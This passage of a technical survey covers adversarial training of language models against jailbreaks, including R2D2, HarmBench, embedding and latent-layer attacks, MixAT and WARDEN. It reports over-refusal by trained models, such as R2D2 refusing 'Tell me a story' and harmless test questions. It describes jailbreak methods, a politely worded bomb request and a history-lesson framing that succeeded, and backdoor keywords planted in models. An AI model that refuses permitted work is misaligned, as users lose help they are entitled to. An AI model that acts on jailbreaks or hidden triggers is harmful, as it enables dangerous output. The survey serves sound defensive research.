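The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s. Training started from Mistral 7B, a base model with no chat training, and the ordinary conversations came from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues.

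The run used 20,000 GCG steps, about as many as 40 full attacks of 500 steps each. Xhonneux and colleagues took larger settings from the project's code repository: 2,000 updates with 32 attacks per update, or 16 times as many attack steps. Their estimate that attacks on embeddings reduce training compute by a factor of 299 depends on those settings.

### Three losses

Let $x$ be an attacked prompt, $t$ its target opening and $r$ a fixed refusal. Let $u$ be an ordinary user message and $y$ a good reply to it. R2D2 minimizes the sum of three losses:

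$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log p_\theta(r\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid u)$$

Minimizing the away loss makes the target less likely. The loss rises with the target's probability, which GCG tries to raise, so the attacker's best suffix also maximizes the loss, as in the min-max formula. Its gradient is the gradient of $\log p_\theta(t\mid x)$ multiplied by $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the target. If a target has ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, $p$ is 0.35 and the factor is 0.54. If each token has a probability of 0.5, both $p$ and the factor are about 0.001, so the away loss as written matters mainly when an attack has almost succeeded.

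The simpler loss, $\log p$, has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing $p$ long after the target has become improbable. Xhonneux and colleagues nevertheless preferred it for their own method and added a cutoff. When they tried R2D2's away loss, they could not find a model that was both robust and useful.

The toward loss prevents the model from replacing one compliant opening with another. If the refusal has a probability of 0.98, all replies that begin differently share the remaining 0.02. The loss does not rule out a refusal followed by the harmful answer.

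Danskin's theorem doesn't cover the toward loss because GCG doesn't search for the prompt that makes a refusal least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues suggested running a second attack against the refusal, but left it for later work because of the extra computation.

The utility loss keeps the model from refusing everything. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2's developers found it necessary because the model otherwise gave a generic refusal.

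### How much of the inner problem the pool solves

Each stored attack comes up about once every 22 updates. In between, the model changes and the attack becomes stale. Suppose that its score, the log-probability of the target, was within $\tau$ of the best possible score. If the parameters then move a distance $d$, and no prompt's score changes by more than $G$ per unit of distance, the new shortfall is at most

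$$\tau+2Gd$$

because the best score can rise by at most $Gd$ and the stored attack's score can fall by at most $Gd$. A good attack therefore remains fairly good if the model changes slowly, and five GCG steps may be enough to repair it. This gives reusing an attack on the same request a better justification than free training has for reusing a perturbation on different images.

The bound is useful only if $\tau$ was small initially. An attack that is never restarted gets about 111 GCG steps over the whole run, less than a quarter of a full attack, and restarts remove more than half of the original pool within 200 updates. Training also lowers the scores of the stored attacks it has just used, so they weaken faster than an average prompt would. Restarts help the search leave suffixes that the model has learned to resist, but they also discard the progress made on those suffixes.

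R2D2 maintains moderately good suffixes for 180 requests as the model changes. It comes close to the inner maximum only if good suffixes are common enough for a short search to find.

### HarmBench

HarmBench contains 400 harmful text requests and 110 requests that include an image. Of the text requests, 200 are self-contained, 100 refer to a supplied context (such as a description of a particular computer system), and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Mazeika and colleagues set aside 320 of the text requests for testing and barred anyone from tuning an attack or defence on them.

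For each prompt, the model generates 512 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. A classifier then judges whether the reply carries out the request or clearly tries to, so code with errors still counts. If the request is for copyrighted text, the reply must contain that text. Because the classifier reads the whole reply, a model can't score well just by avoiding the opening that GCG optimizes for.

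Mazeika and colleagues report a GCG success rate of 5.9 percent against R2D2, compared with 31.8 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2 percent for Llama 2 13B Chat, previously the most robust models against GCG. The table gives success rates in percent on the held-out requests, where the GCG figure differs slightly. Zephyr 7B is another chat model built on Mistral 7B and was not trained to avoid harmful replies.

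| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.4 | 6.3 | 31.9 |
| GCG suffixes made on other models | 60.9 | 0.0 | 19.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 59.7 | 5.0 | 16.6 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.5 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| AutoDAN | 75.6 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| PAP | 32.4 | 24.8 | 2.7 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 63.7 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| PAIR | 59.1 | 47.8 | 9.4 |
| TAP | 67.8 | 61.9 | 9.1 |
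| Request without any attack | 67.8 | 15.0 | 0.6 |

AutoPrompt is an older suffix search similar to GCG. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreaks and improves them with a genetic algorithm. The next four attacks use a language model to write the prompts. PAP applies persuasion techniques, stochastic few-shot imitates earlier prompts that came close to working, and PAIR revises its prompt based on the target model's replies. TAP does the same as PAIR but explores several revisions at once.

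Seven of the 16 text attacks in HarmBench optimize a suffix token by token. Their average success rate is 62.7 percent against Zephyr and 2.8 percent against R2D2. The other nine, which include the plain request, average 62.7 percent against Zephyr and 31.7 percent against R2D2. Llama 2 7B Chat shows the opposite pattern, with the suffix attacks averaging 13.8 percent and the others 4.2 percent. Its developers had trained it over several rounds against attacks written by people. Each model is thus most robust to the kind of attack it was trained against. Mazeika and colleagues suggested that robustness to a wider range of attacks may require training against several different ones.

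HarmBench also reported that R2D2 improved on Zephyr under every attack, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. R2D2, unlike Zephyr, was trained to refuse harmful requests, which probably explains much of the fall from 67.8 to 15.0 percent on plain requests. A better control would be a model trained with the same losses on requests without suffixes.

### An attack weaker than no attack

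Against R2D2, GCG succeeds 6.3 percent of the time, while the plain request with no suffix succeeds 15.0 percent of the time. For requests that refer to a context, GCG succeeds 23.5 percent of the time and the plain request 50.6 percent. An attacker can always leave out the suffix, so GCG's success rate is well below the true worst case. In adversarial training on images, an attack that does worse than the unchanged input is a sign that the search has stopped working.

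Other, more favourable evidence shows that R2D2 did more than learn to mislead a five-step search. The GCG attack used for testing ran much longer than the one used in training, but still could not reach a low loss against the trained model. Suffixes made on other models also failed completely. In the ImageNet experiments of 2017, by contrast, transferred attacks did better than direct ones, which exposed gradient masking.

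Two explanations fit both sets of results. The model may have learned to refuse when an odd string follows a request, which would make GCG suffixes counterproductive. Or GCG may have the wrong objective, since it maximizes the probability of one opening that training has made very unlikely, while a plain request may get a harmful reply that opens differently. In the second case the problem is the surrogate loss, and a better search for the same opening would not help.

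### Refusing to tell a story

R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge. Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat version of the same base model, scored 6.5. Zephyr scored 7.34, but unlike R2D2, it had also received preference training. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training could greatly improve robustness while preserving general performance.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a drawback that this score did not show. A chat model normally receives each message inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Safety tests use the template, but common tests of usefulness such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, usually don't. A model can therefore look robust with the template and useful without it, even if it is never both under the same conditions.

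With the template on, R2D2 answered 17 of 40 harmless requests, while Zephyr answered all of them. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". It also explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. On 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, R2D2 refused 308, or about 5 percent, and Zephyr refused none. How often R2D2 refuses therefore depends heavily on how a request is phrased.

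The harmful training requests were mostly short commands such as "Give instructions", and Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that R2D2 had overfitted to their grammar. The utility loss doesn't prevent this if ordinary conversations contain few commands of the same form. The model can then lower all three losses by refusing commands, much as an image classifier can lower its loss by reading the label from the attack pattern.

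This habit also affects the robustness results, because HarmBench's requests are commands too, and a model that refuses commands in general gets credit for refusing the harmful ones. Some protection remained when Xhonneux and colleagues reworded harmful requests politely. R2D2 complied with 12.5 percent of them, compared with 52.5 percent for Zephyr, though they warned that the classifier had missed some harmful replies in this test.

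### R2D2 in later evaluations

Later tests confirmed that R2D2 resists GCG but remains vulnerable to other attacks and often fails to answer harmless requests. In *MixAT* (2025), GCG never succeeded against the released model, but PAP succeeded on 65 percent of harmful requests and jailbreaks written by people succeeded on 45 percent. At least one of the attacks worked on 77.5 percent of harmful requests. The model answered 30 percent of the harmless requests. On XSTest, which measures whether a model answers safe questions that look unsafe, it scored 33.6 percent, compared with 98.8 percent for Zephyr.

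Results for individual attacks vary widely between studies. *MixAT* reports a 7.5 percent success rate for PAIR, HarmBench reports 47.8 percent, and Xhonneux and colleagues report 60 percent in a table but 40 percent in their text. PAIR's success depends on the language model that writes its prompts and on how many attempts it gets, so differences in setup may explain much of the variation. The share of requests on which at least one attack works is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do.

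R2D2's protection also depended on the training attack when others applied the method to new models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) used it on three vulnerable small models, replacing GCG with an attack called SimpleAdaptive. The average success rate across attacks fell from 58 to 10 percent, and SimpleAdaptive no longer worked at all. PAIR and PAP still succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and training hardly affected Crescendo, which builds up to a harmful request over several messages.

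*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out that the R2D2 experiments also did not test suffix searches that choose candidate tokens in other ways, such as asking a language model to fill in a blank. These searches would produce suffixes that read more like ordinary text, so testing against them could show whether R2D2 resists suffixes in general or mainly recognizes odd strings.

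Even with a persistent pool, the search still required a lot of computation. *MixAT* puts the training time at over 100 processor-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters, consistent with the original 16 hours on eight processors. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training as computationally infeasible at the scale of modern language models, partly because of repeated searches over tokens. By late 2024, *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* had reported similar or better robustness with about 1,700 times fewer passes through the model, by changing the model's internal vectors instead of searching for suffixes.

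## Training on continuous perturbations inside language models, 2024 to 2026

Almost all of R2D2's computation went to searching for suffixes. In 2024, several groups took the gradient steps that had worked on images and applied them to the vectors inside the model instead of to the text. This makes the search fast, but a user could not enter the resulting attacks as text. Training against them nevertheless made many real jailbreaks less successful, and it is still not clear why.

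### Attacks on the embeddings of a prompt

Xhonneux and colleagues start from a harmful request of $n$ tokens, with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_n$, and a harmful continuation $t$. The attacker may move each embedding by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$ and tries to make the continuation as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\|\delta_1\|_2,\dots,\|\delta_n\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta(t\mid e_1+\delta_1,\dots,e_n+\delta_n)$$

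The search takes ten steps along the sign of the gradient. The distance $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the average length of the model's token embeddings, since the same distance matters more when embeddings are short. The fraction is 0.05 to 0.075 for models with 7 billion parameters and 0.05 to 0.3 for two smaller ones.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses the same three kinds of loss as R2D2 (away, toward and utility). Ordinary messages make up seven eighths of its training data. To keep the model from over-optimizing the away and toward losses, CAT reduces the gradient of each to a thousandth of its size once that loss passes a set value.

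A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It adapts a method for training on preferences between two answers. Let $X$ be the list of embeddings, $\delta$ the attack found, $r$ the refusal and $p_0$ the model before training. CAPO minimizes

$$\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(r\mid X+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid X)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(t\mid X+\delta)}{p_0(t\mid X)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the last term is 2, so the loss is zero when the trained model's odds of the refusal against the harmful text, under attack, are $e^2\approx 7.4$ times the original model's odds without an attack. If the original model gave the refusal twice the probability of the harmful text, the trained model should give it about 15 times the probability under attack. The loss rises beyond that point, so moving the model ever further from the original does not reduce it.

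The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after training, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, the conversation test.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 | 8.1 → 7.4 |
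| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 8.1 → 7.5 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.3 → 6.0 |

(Xhonneux and colleagues label the Zephyr model CAPO in their results table but discuss it as CAT in the text.)

These rates come from 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Zero successes are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. Most of the drops under GCG and AutoDAN are too large to be due to chance. PAIR, which uses a language model to reword the request, still worked on Mistral more than three-quarters of the time, and it worked on the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini as often as on the original model.

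The damage to usefulness depends on the test. CAT lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 54.3 to 50.7 percent. But in 2026, Fu and Wang ran CAT on a later version of Mistral and had another model compare its answers with those of a fixed reference model. Mistral's win rate fell from 91 to 16 percent. The training evidently damages a model's ability to write answers much more than its ability to choose among given ones.

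### Attacks on hidden layers

A language model passes its vectors through dozens of layers, each of which changes them a little more. Latent adversarial training (LAT) lets the attacker perturb the vectors partway through. If $f_\theta$ stands for the layers below the perturbation and $g_\theta$ for those above it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

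Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this objective to prepare models for failures not yet found. They hypothesized that hidden layers represent concepts more abstractly than text does, so perturbing those layers could set off a failure even if the prompt that triggers it was unknown. They did not expect real attackers to have access to the hidden layers. They chose the layer to perturb by trial and error, settling on the fourth of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat, and clipped the perturbed vectors to the range of values in the current batch to keep them from becoming wholly unrealistic.

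To simulate unknown failures, a study of latent adversarial training (LAT) planted backdoors in models and then trained them on data without the triggers. For an ImageNet classifier, it measured the area under the curve that plots robustness against ordinary accuracy. Training against hidden-layer attacks improved this area by 68 percent more than training against pixel attacks did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a pasted patch. For backdoors triggered by natural features, the difference was only 1.5 percent. In text classification, LAT's advantage over training against embedding attacks was about 1 percent. In text generation, LAT removed backdoors better on one dataset, and training against embedding attacks did so on another. Some settings of both methods strengthened the backdoors. The study did not test jailbreaks.

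Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a particular harmful reply to aim for, as CAT does. Their attacker perturbs four layers, with a separate limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation at each. It changes only the vectors at the prompt's positions, because the attacker and trainer work with different replies. When the attacker had no target reply and only tried to make the right answer less likely, the trained models did about as well against some jailbreaks and much worse against others.

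They combined LAT with embedding attacks and compared the result with refusal training alone, which uses the same kind of losses but no attacks. These are the success rates on Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| Training | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Refusal training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
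| With embedding and hidden-layer attacks | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's own reply. Many-shot prompts, here combined with GCG, contain a long series of examples in which an assistant complies.

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG, but it made PAIR slightly more successful, and the perturbations matter more there. The table doesn't separate the effects of the hidden-layer and embedding attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues tested them separately on Llama 2, where training with embedding attacks had already reduced PAIR's success rate to 3.0 percent and GCG's to 1.9 percent, so LAT had little left to improve.

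Backdoors gave a clearer test of LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that turned harmful on seeing a secret keyword and trained them on ordinary preference data that didn't contain the keyword. Preference training alone hardly helped. For one of the keywords, the score a separate safety model gave to the replies rose from −10.1 before training to −4.3 with preference training alone and 2.5 with LAT added. LAT's attacker could trigger the harmful behaviour without the keyword by perturbing the model's internal activations.

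### How much cheaper it is

An embedding attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes for the five GCG steps that R2D2 takes on each prompt, about 128 times as many. The savings for a whole training run vary with what one counts:

| Method compared with R2D2 | Measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| CAPO | Passes through the model | 299 times |
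| CAT | Passes through the model | 708 times |
| Embedding and hidden-layer attacks together | Passes through the model | 729 times |
| Embedding and hidden-layer attacks together | Processor hours | 36 times |
| CAT, as *MixAT* measured it | Processor hours | about 10 times |

The pass counts for CAPO and CAT assume the larger R2D2 settings. With the published settings, R2D2's attacks take about 10 million passes, and the reduction falls to roughly 19-fold for CAPO and 44-fold for CAT. The advantage is smaller still in processor hours, partly because a processor can test many GCG candidates in parallel but has to take gradient steps one after another. *MixAT* estimates the cost for a 7-billion-parameter model at $192 with R2D2, $20 with CAT and $8 with LAT. The difference is still large enough to make it practical to run a new search for every training example, which was impractical with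 R2D2.

### Two sets that hardly meet

As with word substitutions in classifiers, robustness in the embedding ball guarantees robustness to text only if the ball contains the attacked text. The ball around a request of $n$ tokens contains only lists of $n$ vectors. Adding a suffix of $m$ tokens makes a list of $n+m$ vectors, so the ball doesn't contain the attacked prompt for any value of $\varepsilon$.

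Attacks that replace tokens keep the number of tokens the same, but they probably move the embeddings farther than $\varepsilon$ allows. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Two embeddings at right angles are 1.41 apart, 28 times the allowed distance. Two tokens are within reach of each other only if the angle between their embeddings is less than 3 degrees. Real embeddings vary in length and some near-duplicates may be that close, but the ball around a typical prompt is likely to contain no other prompt. It contains infinitely many lists of vectors that correspond to no text, which a suffix search can't reach. Neither the ball nor the set of token attacks contains the other, so a low loss over one doesn't limit the loss over the other.

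Making the ball larger doesn't solve this. A ball wide enough to contain every replacement of every token would also contain all harmless requests of the same length, and the model would be trained to refuse those too. The radius has to stay small for the same reason that an image perturbation has to leave the picture recognizable.

In chat models such as Llama, the hidden vector at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore doesn't change the request's own vectors in any layer. It affects only later positions, including the markers that end the user's message, so a hidden-layer attack that covers these markers could imitate the suffix's effect there. Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks, meaning that they can do everything input attacks can and more. That holds if the limit on the perturbation's size is at least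 as large as the changes that real prompts cause, but nobody in these studies measured whether it was.

### Evidence that robustness carries over

Since no bound connects the two sets, the evidence for continuous training is experimental. In the most useful experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues trained with CAPO's loss but left out the attack, as a control. GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, so the perturbations must have produced the robustness in those models. This is a better control than R2D2 had, though its result conflicts with the large effect of refusal training alone on Llama 3. The two experiments used different losses, data, models and judges, any of which could explain the conflict.

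Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest using the embedding loss as a proxy because it takes less compute to measure. Their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models. All were versions of Gemma with different CAPO settings, so the correlation may mean only that heavier training improves both losses.

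One plausible explanation is that an embedding perturbation and a suffix, though far apart as inputs, push later layers towards the same internal state, in which the model complies. Training would then make this state harder to reach by any method. This would also fit the weaker results against rewording, since a reworded request may not seem harmful enough to trigger a refusal, and so would not need such a push.

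### An explanation from in-context learning

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model, which has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinearity. Its prompt contains $N$ points with numerical labels and one unlabeled point, whose label the model has to predict. Language models can likewise pick up a rule from examples in the prompt, which is known as in-context learning. In the simplified model, a matrix $W$ turns each point into an embedding, and training perturbs the embeddings by up to $\varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker instead moves the last $M$ points themselves by up to $\rho$, which stands in for a suffix attack.

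They prove that the error under attack, $\mathcal{R}$, satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}\;\le\;\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how much $W$ stretches inputs in different directions. A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound, and Fu and Wang conclude that this explains how perturbed embeddings protect against attacks on the input.

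The proof assumes that training minimizes an upper bound on the real loss, starts from specially chosen weights, and uses embeddings with no more dimensions than the inputs. It also assumes that the test attack moves points by small continuous amounts. Tokens can't move that way, so the theorem doesn't explain the step from continuous to discrete attacks.

The bound is also weaker than it looks. If every singular value is 1, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.05 lowers the fraction by less than a thousandth of a percent. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 2 divides it by 17, but if training then doubles the singular values, the fraction is still half its original size. Miyato and colleagues had normalized their embeddings to prevent this kind of rescaling. The constant term doesn't fall at all. With $W$ fixed, the formula for the trained model implies that its prediction shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$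 grows. A model that always predicts zero can't be misled by the examples, but only because it ignores them.

Fu and Wang used the theorem to design ER-CAT, which adds a penalty on differences between the singular values of the embedding matrix. On Vicuna, it raised the win rate from CAT's 37 percent to 65 percent, while GCG's success rose only from 12.6 to 16.4 percent. On Llama 2, it cut GCG's success from 23.6 to 15.6 percent with little loss in win rate. On Llama 3.1, however, the win rate fell from 46 to 30 percent. ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and this alone could have preserved usefulness. Varying the strength of the penalty fivefold changed the results little. The experiments therefore don't show that the penalty on singular values caused the improvements.

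### Perturbing reworded requests

If the ball around a request leaves out its rewordings, the trainer can put balls around the rewordings as well. *MixAT* does this with PAP, which rewrites a request using one of 40 persuasion techniques. For half of the training batches, it rewrites the request and then runs the embedding attack from the rewritten text. The perturbation set becomes

$$\{\,x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

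where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of rewritten requests. The other half of the batches use the original request. A simpler alternative, DualAT, trains on rewritten requests and on perturbed ones but never perturbs a rewritten request.

The results for Zephyr 7B come from 40 HarmBench requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven attacks worked, counting the plain request as one of the seven. XSTest is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking questions that the model answered.

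| Training | GCG | PAP | PAIR | Any attack | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 85.0 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 5.0 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Rewritten requests only | 55.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 10.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some GCG attacks | 2.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

CAT's embedding perturbations protect well against suffixes but only partly against rewording, while training on rewritten requests has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Combining the two removes most of both weaknesses, and DualAT already achieves much of this. Perturbing the rewritten text as well brings a further gain of only three requests out of 40, though the gain on Llama 3 was five. MixAT's result against PAP is unsurprising because MixAT trains on PAP's rewordings, but PAIR and TAP write their prompts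 differently, and neither succeeded against the MixAT version of Zephyr.

The pattern held for larger models. On Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, at least one attack worked on 82.5 percent of requests after CAT and on 7.5 percent after MixAT. But the MixAT model answered only 47 percent of the XSTest questions, down from 99 percent. Its scores on multiple-choice tests stayed high and again did not reflect this drop.

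The attacks also have to be updated as the model changes during training. When *MixAT* generated them all in advance, using Llama 3 before adversarial training, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 25 to 52.5 percent.

LAT did poorly in the same comparison. The Llama 3 model released by its developers was vulnerable on 40 percent of requests, compared with 82.5 percent for CAT, but *MixAT* could not reproduce this result with the published code and got 67.5 percent. On Zephyr, one retrained version was vulnerable on 97.5 percent of requests. Another was vulnerable on 52.5 percent but scored 22.9 percent on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25 percent. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that the choice of data, layers and perturbation size matters a great deal.

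### Giving more weight to hard examples

CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss over examples, so a few requests with a very high loss can get lost among many easy ones. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, let the adversary choose the weights of the examples too, within a limit on how far they may depart from equal weights. Their method, WARDEN, measures this departure by KL divergence, and the worst weights then have a simple form:

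$$q_i\;\propto\;\exp(L_i/\tau)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ after the attack, and $\tau$ controls how evenly the weights are spread. With losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, the hardest example gets 82 percent of the weight when $\tau=1$ and 44 percent when $\tau=5$. WARDEN can learn $\tau$ along with the model or recompute the best value at every update.

Danskin's theorem applies to this extra maximization without the usual difficulties, because the penalty on unequal weights makes the best weights unique and the formula gives them exactly. Holding them fixed during the update is therefore correct. The search for the perturbation is as approximate as before, and WARDEN can't give weight to an attack that the search missed.

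Recomputing $\tau$ at each update cut the average attack success rate on CAPO-trained Mistral from 44.1 to 20.6 percent, with little change in usefulness. With $\tau$ fixed at 5, the attack success rate was 53.6 percent, worse than with equal weights. On CAPO-trained Zephyr, recomputing $\tau$ lowered the rate from 22.6 to 12.1 percent, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5 to 47.5 percent. CAPO does not train on ordinary messages, so nothing in its training offsets the heavier weights on hard examples.

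The gains on top of CAT and MixAT were smaller. On Llama 3, recomputing $\tau$ lowered CAT's average from 6.25 to 4.5 percent, but the publicly released CAT model scored 1.25 percent without any reweighting, so two runs of CAT differed by more than the gain. Zhang and colleagues tested on 40 requests, using plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. They left out PAIR, TAP and PAP, the attacks that had worked best against CAT, so the low averages are little evidence of robustness to rewording.

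### Attacks that still work

Attacks that use a language model to reword requests remain the main threat to models trained only on continuous perturbations, while suffix attacks are the main threat to MixAT. Sheshadri and colleagues also got past their own Llama 3 model manually by presenting a request for weapon instructions as a question about a history lesson. Sampling several replies to the same prompt also helps attackers. When *MixAT* sampled ten replies to each prompt, more randomness hardly changed the average success rate but made it more likely that at least one reply was harmful.

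An attacker who can download a model has stronger options. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the embedding perturbation, they could make all their trained models begin a compliant answer to every request. They rightly present this as a check that training had not simply masked the gradients, but anyone with the weights could do the same. An attacker with the weights can also train the model further. In related experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues made models forget hazardous knowledge and then retrained them on just two examples of the forgotten material. This restored 75 percent of the lost performance on average, or 60 percent when LAT had been used in the forgetting.

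## Cheap attacks in language-model training and the test for catastrophic overfitting

CAT and CAPO take ten gradient steps to attack each harmful training example. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that these steps make training about an order of magnitude slower, so a one-step attack would save most of that time. On images, however, one-step training could destroy all robustness to multi-step attacks within an epoch. No published experiment appears to test directly whether this also happens in a chat model. The evidence comes from one small trial on a chat model and several studies of text classifiers.

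### Collapse, poor transfer and refusal

In catastrophic overfitting, a model trained against a weak attack fails against a stronger search of the same perturbation set. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training data. The overfitting also occurred with a second one-step attack in that study, so it isn't specific to FGSM.

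An adversarially trained chat model can also fail in ways unrelated to catastrophic overfitting. After CAT, for example, PAIR still worked against Phi-3-Mini as often as before training, and the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5 to 65 percent. PAIR's success reflects poor transfer, since its rewordings lie outside the embedding ball and could succeed even if training had solved the inner problem perfectly. The refusals, like R2D2's refusal to tell a story, occur on requests that involve no attack. A longer inner search might fix neither problem, and it could increase the refusals.

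### One step instead of ten

Xhonneux and colleagues tried one-step CAPO on Gemma 2B in a preliminary experiment, setting the step size equal to the radius of the ball and keeping the other settings from the ten-step version. The table gives changes from the original model in percentage points. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easy and a challenging part.

| Training | GCG success | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, challenging |
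|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step attack | −52.5 | −1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
| One-step attack | −62.5 | −2.5 | −4.6 | −5.0 |
| No attack | −2.5 | −0.1 | +9.4 | +10.7 |

One step seems to protect slightly better against GCG but reduce usefulness slightly more. The GCG difference is only four successes across 40 requests, which could easily be chance.

These figures don't measure collapse, because GCG adds a suffix and the ball contains no suffixes. They do make an early collapse unlikely, because training after a collapse is much like training without an attack. A model that collapsed early should have ended near the no-attack version's 67.5 percent, not at 7.5 percent. A collapse near the end of training could still have gone unnoticed, since resistance to suffixes might outlast resistance inside the ball.

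A many-step embedding attack inside the training ball would show whether the one-step model collapsed. Xhonneux and colleagues ran such attacks on ten-step models and found them more robust than the originals, but they report none on the one-step model. Their other check, an attack with no limit on the perturbation, broke every model, so it can't distinguish a robust model from a collapsed one. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that 500-step embedding attacks essentially always succeeded against every defence unless something restricted the attacker.

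That study restricted the attacker to a fraction of the coordinates, for example 112 of the 3,584 in each Gemma 2 9B embedding. It did not limit distance, because successful attacks had barely changed the length or direction of the embeddings. Moving an embedding by 5 percent of its length, at right angles to it, gives a cosine of 0.999 with the original, so some of those attacks may have been inside a ball of the size that CAT uses. A model that resists a few attack steps in such a ball might therefore not resist 500.

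Fu and Wang's theoretical analysis assumes that the attacker finds the worst perturbation exactly, so it can't be used to predict what happens when a short search misses that perturbation.

### Step counts in text classifiers

In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) trained BERT against attacks that take a single gradient step on the embeddings. Their method, FAT, starts each attack from a small random perturbation with the same signs as the one it found for that text in the previous epoch. FAT needs two backward passes per text in each epoch and five-step PGD needs six, so they compared 30 epochs of FAT with 10 epochs of PGD training. The table gives accuracy under the TextFooler attack, in percent. AG News consists of news articles sorted by topic, and in QNLI the model must decide whether a sentence answers a question.

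| Training | IMDB | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 20.5 | 5.3 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 26.3 | 37.2 | 28.1 |
| FAT, 1 step | 70.8 | 62.3 | 48.3 |

The comparison doesn't show that one step is better than five. Yang and colleagues took the first two rows from another group's paper. They also did not train a model for 30 epochs without an attack, so the gain could come partly from longer training.

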